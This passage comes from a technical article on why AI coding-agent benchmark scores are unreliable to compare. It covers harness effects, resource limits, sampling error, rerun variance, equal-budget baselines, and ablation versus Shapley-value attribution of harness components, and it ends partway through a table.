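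The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in pass rate was within the noise (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised the pass rate by almost 4 points, more than preventing crashes could explain. The extra memory also let agents use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. In total, going from strict enforcement to no limit raised the pass rate by 6 points (p < 0.01).

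Memory limits can favor one model over another, as in the task `bn-fit-modify`, which requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. This works with ample memory, but under tight limits it crashes the container before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library and succeed in both cases.

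The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 points on 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with several of its own models but has not rigorously tested others. It advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

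### Two harnesses, two scores

Replacing the whole harness changes many of these influences at once. The table shows some of the largest score differences for a single model.

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low effort), SWE-bench Verified Mini | 6% in HAL Generalist | 54% in SWE-agent | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% in HAL Generalist | 68% in SWE-agent | 34 |
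| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench Hard | 42% in CORE-Agent | 78% in Claude Code | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Bench Hard | 42% in Claude Code | 51% in CORE-Agent | 9 |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% in R2E-Gym | 63.5% in nano-agent | 28.6 |

The first two rows come from HAL's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random subset of 50 tasks. o4-mini solved 27 tasks in one harness and 3 in the other. HAL Generalist is meant to work on many benchmarks, not only coding ones, and SWE-agent did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made on this subset. Some of the low scores are so close to zero that they look more like a breakdown than a weaker strategy. OpenAI's o3 scored 46% in one harness and 0% in the other, even though the model calls for the 0% run cost $586, $102 more than for the other run. If a model cannot work with a harness's format, the gap measures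 incompatibility, and a small fix might remove most of it.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Opus 4.5's score nearly doubled when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent. (The score later rose to 95% when the HAL team corrected grading errors.) This surprised the team, which had built CORE-Agent to compare models in one harness, assuming that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and got in the way of a stronger one. The team did not determine which explanation was right. A bigger budget is an unlikely explanation, since the higher-scoring run cost $87 and the lower-scoring one $169, according to HAL's pages for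 *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

Bjarnason and colleagues' Devstral-2 figures have the strongest statistical support because they are averages of ten runs on all 500 tasks. Their results also show how much the gap depends on the model. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym, where its developers had trained it, and 31.4% in nano-agent, only 3 points lower.

An often-cited gap on SWE-bench Pro is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The first figure comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which lists the model at 45.89% ± 3.60 on 731 public tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the second from Morph, and a chart by Quesma (2026) marks it as self-reported.

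Other runs on SWE-bench Pro suggest a smaller difference. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, tested Opus 4.5 on the same 731 tasks and got 49.75% in Claude Code, 50.21% in Cursor and 51.80% in Auggie. Joobandi's company sells Auggie and had an interest in the ranking, but the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a similar 51.4% in Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness, and lists Anthropic's own figure as 51.6%. In these runs, Opus 4.5 scored about 4 to 6 points higher than it did in SWE-agent, rather than 9.5. Conditions also varied within Scale's leaderboard, where some entries had a limit of 50 turns and others 250, and the top three ran in mini-SWE-agent.

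In other comparisons, the effect of the harness ranges from large to almost none. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT models did better in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, by 25% for GPT-5 but only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. Morph summarizes a test by engineers at the research institute imec in which GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 32 and 33 of 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in three harnesses. The harness in which it solved 33 cost half as much to run as the others. A large effect for one pairing of model and harness therefore doesn't show that the next model will have one.

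### How far chance can move a score

Even if evaluators held all of this constant, the pass rate would still be an estimate from a limited number of attempts. Suppose an agent solves a share p of all tasks of some kind, and an evaluator gives it one attempt at each of n such tasks. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically lands from p, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7.1 points, for 50 tasks and 2.2 points for 500. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of p, so an agent that solves half of all such tasks could easily score anywhere from 36% to 64% on SWE-bench Verified Mini, and from 46% to 54% on the full set. On HAL's leaderboard, for example, two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 in the same harness scored 54% and 68%. Scale Labs reports a margin of 3.6 points for Opus 4.5 on 731 tasks, which is two standard errors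 by the same formula.

The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100%, but so do the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5 (97.0%), DeepSeek V4 Pro (96.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (96.2%) lead Vals AI's archived SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, dated September 2026, all using mini-SWE-agent. The standard error at 97% is just under 0.8 points, about the same as the gap between the first and third models, which is 0.8 points, or four tasks.

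When two agents attempt the same tasks, the uncertainty of the gap depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If the first agent alone solved b tasks and the second alone solved c, then

SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The first section's example compared scores of 62% and 58% on 500 tasks. If b = 20 and c = 0, the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 4-point gap. If b = 210 and c = 190, the standard error is 4.0 points, and chance could easily produce the gap. Readers can do this calculation only if the evaluator publishes results for each task.

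### What happens when evaluators run the test again

The standard error of a single run combines two kinds of chance: which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and how each attempt happens to go. If the agent's chance of solving task i is pᵢ, then

p(1 − p) = (variance of pᵢ across tasks) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Scores from reruns of the same tasks should vary less than the standard error suggests, because they reflect only the randomness between runs and not the choice of tasks. Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the same 300 tasks and recorded scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. The standard deviation was 0.49 percentage points, while the standard error formula for a single run gives 2.2. A typical run solved 18% of the tasks, but 33% were solved in at least one of the six runs.

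Bjarnason and colleagues studied reruns on a much larger scale. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two harnesses and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trajectories in total. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9% and ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Someone who ran it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a 5-point improvement.

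When DeepSWE-preview ran in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5. Setting the temperature to 0 moved that point to token 56, still very early in the attempt, and did not reduce the spread of scores. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next step, so a small difference can lead to a different command, a different output and eventually a different patch.

Results on individual tasks can vary widely between runs. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that on one task, one run earned 19 of 28 points and another earned none, although the software started in the same state.

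To find out how many runs a comparison needs, Bjarnason and colleagues used a standard power calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two agents, both in points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

runs = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

The standard deviations in the study ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, which leads to these numbers of runs per agent:

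| True difference | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Nine runs of two agents on 500 tasks come to 9,000 attempts, or about 3.8 billion tokens at the study's average length. The researchers acknowledge that this is expensive for a university group, but a single run isn't enough to support a claimed gain of 2 points. The figures may not apply exactly to current products. The models in the study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and neither harness ever shortened its context, which commercial harnesses often do.

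The table applies to comparing agents on these 500 tasks. Reruns help much less when the claim is about similar tasks in general. Based on the study's figures for Devstral-2, going from one run to ten reduces the standard error only from about 2.2 points to 1.9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and reducing that requires more tasks.

Reruns also can't correct a fault that affects every run. If the grading software stops slow tests after 60 seconds, all nine runs will fail the same tasks, and their agreement will make the score look more reliable than it is. Other faults vary over time. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows the model's replies, though they did not measure this formally. They suggest spreading runs over several times and days, since nine runs in one afternoon could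 all share the same slow connection.

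## Weak baselines and unequal budgets

Researchers usually argue for a new agent component by comparing an agent that has it with a baseline, a simpler system without it. They then credit the component with the whole performance gap, even if the new agent also made more attempts, used more tokens or had information the baseline lacked. Repeating the same comparison does not reveal this mistake.

### What retries can do on their own

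Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the attempts are independent, and the agent can reliably tell whether an attempt worked, for example by running tests. It fails only if all k attempts fail, so

P(solved) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within three attempts is 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. Suppose a developer adds a "reflection" step, in which the model writes a paragraph about what went wrong after a failure and tries again, up to twice. Even if the paragraph has no effect, the pass rate rises from 40% to 78.4%. A fair baseline would get the same two retries without the paragraph. If the reflecting agent scored 80%, reflection would account for only 1.6 points of the 40-point gain.

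The gain depends on the success signal. Without one, the agent has no way to choose between its three answers, and picking at random brings it back to 40%. Retrying also makes the agent about twice as expensive to run, because an agent that stops when it succeeds makes 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 attempts per task on average.

Real agents gain less from extra attempts than the formula predicts, because their failures are concentrated on hard tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that five attempts raised DeepSWE-preview's pass rate from 34.4% to 52.9%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, the rate would have reached 88%. The extra attempts still added 18.5 points without any new component.

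### Complex coding agents against simple retries

In April 2024, a Princeton team checked whether published coding agents did better than this kind of repetition (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *AI Agents That Matter*). They reran three agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with example tests. Reflexion takes notes, LDB debugs a faulty program by tracing it as it runs, and LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions.

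The team also built three baselines, all of which stop as soon as a program passes the example tests. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts vary more. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves up to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4. The table gives averages over five runs.

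| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS and Reflexion scored slightly lower than a single call to the model they ran on. LDB with GPT-4 matched warming's score but cost 2.6 times as much, and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming. Escalation scored higher than LDB with GPT-3.5 at less than half the price. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval, so the published gains could not be attributed to debugging, tree search or reflection.

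That does not prove that the components are useless. GPT-4 alone solved nine problems in ten, which left little room for improvement, and Kapoor and colleagues thought such methods might still help on harder tasks like those in SWE-bench. They also noted that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the computing used.

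The same dispute has since come up over code evolution, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and a search procedure decides which ones to build on. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve, an evolution system, and two simple baselines $20 each per problem on nine mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Independent sampling, which asks for many programs and keeps the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second baseline, which also showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat it on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense.

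In one comparison, a plain majority vote over several answers beat automatically designed harnesses on competition mathematics problems held out from the design search. The search had scored each design on only three noisy evaluations, so it tended to select designs that had scored well by luck.

Evolution systems sometimes beat simple sampling. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found that the same baselines did worse than evolution systems in the three domains it tested, though its own method is also simple. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, every method could propose 64 programs per run. Evolution kept finding better programs, while prompting alone improved little after its first few proposals.

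### Gains that came from extra information

A system can have an unfair advantage even when all systems get the same number of attempts. Several papers had reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that two of these methods, including Reflexion, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They tested up to two rounds of review, with and without the answer key, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA).

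| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | Reviewed, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, the model revised only wrong answers, so revising could not lower its score. Without the key, GPT-3.5 turned more correct mathematics answers into wrong ones than the reverse. The key is especially useful on multiple-choice questions. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and making two random guesses among the remaining options whenever the first answer was wrong would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, most of the way to the 89.7% credited to self-correction.

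Instructions can also give a system extra information. One earlier study asked a model to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the opening prompt did not clearly say to use all of them. A review prompt then asked the model to look for missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues repeated this, review raised concept coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the opening prompt, coverage reached 81.8% without review, and adding review lowered it to 75.1%. Gideoni and colleagues found a similar effect in code evolution. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three without the hints.

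These self-correction experiments tested 2023 models that could rely only on their own judgment. A coding agent can also run a program and read the error message, which is the kind of outside feedback Huang and colleagues recommended using. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that agents that ran tests after their last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with the harness, programming language and run length held constant. This is a correlation, but it held for all three models in the analysis.

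Worked examples in a prompt are another source of information. ReAct's original prompts for AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, contained two solved examples in which written "thoughts" alternated with actions. Both examples always showed the same type of task as the one to be solved, such as heating an object or putting it somewhere. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) changed one feature of the examples at a time. They moved all the thoughts to the start, replaced them with a stock phrase unrelated to the task, or took both examples from another type of task.

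| Model | Original prompt | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples of another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

Every model's success rate fell sharply when the examples came from another type of task, even though the types share most of their actions. The GPT models did about as well or better with placebo thoughts, and all three did better when the thoughts did not alternate with actions. Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance came from the similarity of the examples to the task, not from the content of the thoughts. But Claude 3 Opus lost almost 27 points with the placebo, an exception they give little weight. GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60 tasks each, which gives a standard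 error of about 6 points, and the study covers one game and models from early 2024. It provides much stronger evidence that the examples mattered than that the thoughts did not.

### Several agents or one

Multi-agent systems divide a task among several copies of a model, which exchange messages. They usually make more model calls than a single agent, so they should be compared with a baseline that makes the same number of calls. In one debate method, three copies of GPT-3.5 answer a question and then criticize each other's answers over two rounds, producing nine responses in total. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that this method scored 83.0%, a single answer scored 76.7%, and a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The paper that introduced the method had compared it with a majority vote over only three answers.

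The difference in budget can be large. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate among copies of a small reasoning model used 22,346 tokens per question on a set of hard arithmetic problems, compared with 1,811 for a single agent.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

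| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, none of the systems could reason usefully. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, but debate nearly matched it at the larger budgets.

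Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents pass on. Since the agents produce M from C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models do not use long or confusing contexts perfectly, so a team that filters the material could still do better. The researchers tested this by replacing some of the tokens in the context with random ones. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were replaced, but the sequential team did better when 70% were.

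The token budgets were equal only as upper limits. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible thinking as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team. The team used more of its allowance but scored lower. The tests also involved no tools, so they left out most of what language agents do.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025), did include tools. It compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six agent benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a coordinator improved on the single agent by 80.8% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 54%. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last,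 every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The statistical model behind that threshold explains only 37% of the variation in results, so the threshold is a rough guide at best. It is consistent with the MLE-bench results for Malena, the simple harness that did no better with helper agents. The two equal-budget studies suggest that extra computing explains much of the reported advantage of teams, but not all of it on tasks that can be split up easily.

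### Similar scores at very different costs

Harnesses can use very different numbers of tokens to reach similar scores. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models (Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5) in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. They divided all the tokens used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved.

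| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For each model, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so nearly all of the gap comes from its using more tokens per turn.

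Part of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. The published averages work out to about 750 tokens per turn for Goose with Qwen and about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that sends its instructions and a growing history with every call would normally need far more than 750, so Goose's counter may be missing some of the input. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting are one likely cause of the gap, although they consider the 40-fold ratio robust. The totals for the other two harnesses include cached tokens, which providers usually sell at a discount, so the difference in dollars is probably smaller.

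Fifty tasks are also too few to tell how similar the pass rates are. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a larger comparison, found smaller differences in token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi harness and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. Accuracy barely changed for either model. The harness can therefore double one model's token use and barely change another's, which a leaderboard of pass rates would not show.

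### Accuracy-cost curves

To show both results at once, evaluators plot each system's accuracy against its cost. A system is on the Pareto frontier if no other system is at least as accurate and at least as cheap, and better on one of the two. Kapoor and colleagues also allow mixtures. Someone who sends a share q of tasks to system A and the rest to system B can expect

accuracy = q·a_A + (1 − q)·a_B  and  cost = q·c_A + (1 − q)·c_B

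On HumanEval, sending 76% of problems to the warming baseline and 24% to the escalation baseline would cost $1.93, the same as GPT-4 alone, and solve about 91.2% of problems instead of 89.6%. GPT-4 alone is therefore below the cost-accuracy frontier. To justify its cost, a complex agent has to beat such mixtures as well as each individual baseline.

Kapoor and colleagues drew these curves for nine benchmarks on HAL. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one benchmark, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. A higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. One agent cost $171 on a web benchmark and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points. The two agents used different models and different harnesses, so the ninefold difference in cost cannot be attributed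 to either alone.

The frontier also depends on whether cost is measured in dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on HAL's frontier for one benchmark when cost was measured in dollars, and for three of eight when it was measured in tokens. Dollar costs also change as prices do. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollars for people choosing a product and measures of compute for researchers comparing models.

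Even a benchmark's cost in dollars may not match the cost in normal use. NovelQA asks about 2,300 questions on 88 novels, and evaluators give the model a whole novel with all its questions at once. GPT-4 cost $99.80 to run this way. A version that retrieved short passages for each question cost $52.80, with almost the same accuracy. If users asked their questions one at a time, sending the whole novel each time would cost about $2,590.

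### What an equal budget settles

Developers can reply that using more computation is a legitimate way to improve an agent. If two retries fix a customer's bug for a few cents, the customer has a better product. DeepMind's AlphaCode went from solving almost no programming-contest problems to solving over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and over 30% with a million. This reply is a good defense of a claim about the whole system, as long as the developer also reports the cost. It does not support a claim that a particular component caused the gain, since spending the same money without that component might have produced the same gain.

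An equal-budget test addresses that claim by comparing the component with another use of the same resource, such as giving the baseline more attempts. The result can depend on the size of the budget, as when Tran and Kiela's single agent lost at 100 tokens and led at 1,000. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary search strategies with many combinations of independent starts and rounds of improvement. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was best with forty. They recommend reporting results across the whole range.

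The result of a comparison can also depend on which resource is held equal. With a budget of $20 per problem, the simple baselines that Gideoni and colleagues tested finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten, because the baselines could run many programs in parallel. With a time limit instead of a spending limit, the baselines would have had a larger advantage. That comparison would be more relevant to a company with a fixed deadline.

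An equal-budget test measures the design as a whole. A team with a planner, several workers and an aggregator may lose to a single agent because its planner is poor, even if the workers are useful. To identify the cause, researchers have to remove or replace the parts separately, or use a method such as Shapley values to divide the result among them.

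## Measuring what each part of the harness contributes

Researchers usually measure what a part of a harness contributes by ablation. They remove the part, keep everything else the same, run the benchmark again, and take the drop in the score as its contribution. The comparison fails if anything else changes too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists things to hold fixed, including the model, the prompt, the choice of tasks, the token budget, the harness version and the scoring.

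Even a well-controlled ablation only shows what the part adds to the parts that remain.

### Adding parts and removing them give different answers

Take an invented agent with two optional parts, tools and planning, and these scores:

| | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 20 | 22 |
| With tools | 40 | 36 |

A researcher who starts from the full agent and removes one part at a time will credit tools with 36 − 22 = 14 points and planning with 36 − 40 = −4. Another researcher, who starts from the bare agent and adds one part at a time, will credit tools with 40 − 20 = 20 points and planning with 22 − 20 = 2. Planning looks harmful in the first study and slightly useful in the second, although neither researcher has made a mistake. The real gain from having both parts is 36 − 20 = 16 points, but the first researcher's credits add up to 10 and the second's to 22.

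The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the parts, which is their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains:

interaction = 16 − (20 + 2) = −6

In this example, adding the two parts separately overstates their joint gain by 6 points, and removing them separately understates it by 6. The error can be much larger. If a harness has two checks that catch exactly the same mistakes, and either one alone adds 10 points, removing one changes nothing because the other still works. An ablation therefore measures zero contribution from each. Ablation overstates the joint gain when two parts are useless without each other, such as a search tool that returns file numbers and a reader that only accepts file numbers. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so an ablation counts the same points twice.

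*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo et al., 2026) reports enough scores to check this on a real agent. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, translated 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. It ran with up to three aids: error messages from the Lean compiler, a search tool for looking up definitions, and draft translations from a smaller model trained for the job. A translation counted as correct if it compiled and two models agreed that it meant the same as the original.

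| Other aids | Without compiler feedback | With compiler feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 61.25% |
| Translator | 24.50% | 58.75% |
| Search | 33.00% | 62.00% |
| Both | 36.00% | 60.50% |

Together, the three aids raised the score by 40.75 points. When each was added alone to the bare model, feedback raised the score by 41.5 points, search by 13.25 and the translator by 4.75, for a total of 59.5. When each was removed alone from the full agent, the score fell by 24.5 points without feedback and 1.75 without search, but rose by 1.5 without the translator. These three changes add up to a net drop of 24.75.

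Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the overlap to search and compiler feedback both using the same installed copy of Lean's library, so the agent can learn much the same things from either. Search still cut the number of compiler calls by 30% when the agent had feedback but no translator. An ablation that measured only accuracy would not show this reduction.

### Ablations of coding harnesses

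Most studies of coding agents test far fewer combinations. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent improve a simple harness over ten rounds, which raised GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. They then added each improved part on its own to the original harness. The new memory raised the score by 5.6 points, the new tools by 3.3, and the new middleware (code that runs between the model's turns, for example to force a final check) by 2.2. The new system prompt lowered it by 2.3 points.

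Lin and colleagues point out that the three gains add up to 11.1 points, while the full harness gained only 7.3. They explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all push the agent to check its work again before finishing, so together they waste turns. This is plausible, but their sum leaves out the prompt's loss of 2.3 points. Including it brings the total to 8.8, and the remaining gap of 1.5 points is little more than one task out of 89.

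In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness called NanoHarness by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. They tested it on ProgramBench, whose 200 tasks each require an agent to write a whole program that behaves like a given one. The table shows how some of these additions changed the score, in points.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
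| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Helper agents for this type of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and a library of written skills brought smaller gains, and general-purpose helpers, with roles such as architect and tester, lowered the scores. The helpers that worked were told to study the original program's behavior, compare outputs and review the submission. Those instructions fit ProgramBench closely, so part of their benefit may come from the information they give about the task, as with the worked examples in ReAct's prompts.

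The complete NanoHarness also includes compression, which lowered both models' scores when Hu and colleagues added it alone. They report no run of the complete harness without compression, so it is unclear whether removing it would raise the score further or the other parts compensate for its effect. Compression also more than halved prompt tokens, partly because attempts ended much earlier, so a comparison at equal cost might have favored it more.

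### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint gain among the members of a group. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes its later use in economics, political science and machine learning. When the rule is applied to an agent, the members are the parts of the harness and the gain is the increase in the score.

The idea is to add the parts to the bare agent one by one and credit each part with the change in the score when it arrives. The credits depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all possible orders. The invented agent has two:

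- Tools first: tools add 20, then planning adds −4.
- Planning first: planning adds 2, then tools add 14.

Tools therefore get (20 + 14) / 2 = 17 points, and planning gets (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1. These add up to the real gain of 16.

For the general formula, let N be the set of all n parts, and let v(S) be the score when only the parts in the set S are switched on. The Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

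where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what part i adds to the parts in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly those parts come before i.

The values add up to v(N) − v(∅) because the credits within each order do. A part that never changes the score gets zero, and two parts with the same effect in every combination get equal values. The Shapley value is the only rule that has these properties and also gives, for the average of two benchmarks, the average of the values for each.

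In the Lean study, the formula gives compiler feedback a weight of 1/3 for its effect on the bare model, 1/6 each for its effects alongside one other aid, and 1/3 for its effect alongside both:

41.5/3 + 34.25/6 + 29.0/6 + 24.5/3 ≈ 32.5

The same calculation gives search 7.0 points and the translator 1.2, and the three values add up to the full gain of 40.75, apart from rounding. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler average, the main effect, which weights all four combinations of the other aids equally. It gives 32.3, 6.8 and 0.9, close to the Shapley values, but main effects need not add up to the total gain. The 95% confidence interval for the translator runs from −2.1 to 4.0, so the study can't show whether the translator helps on average.

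### Replacing one module at a time

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied the formula to an agent with four modules in their benchmark, CapaBench. The planning module divides a task into subtasks, and the reasoning module decides what to do next. The action module turns that decision into a command or an answer, and the reflection module analyzes failures. Each module runs on a language model, by default the small Llama 3 8B. The researchers varied which modules ran on Llama and which on a second model, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Here v(S) is the success rate when the second model runs the modules in S.

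They tested nine models this way on more than 1,500 tasks, ranging from online shopping to theorem proving. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest of the nine. The last four columns are Shapley values in points, and in each row they add up to the difference between the two scores, apart from rounding.

| Tasks | All Llama | All Claude | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection |
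|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
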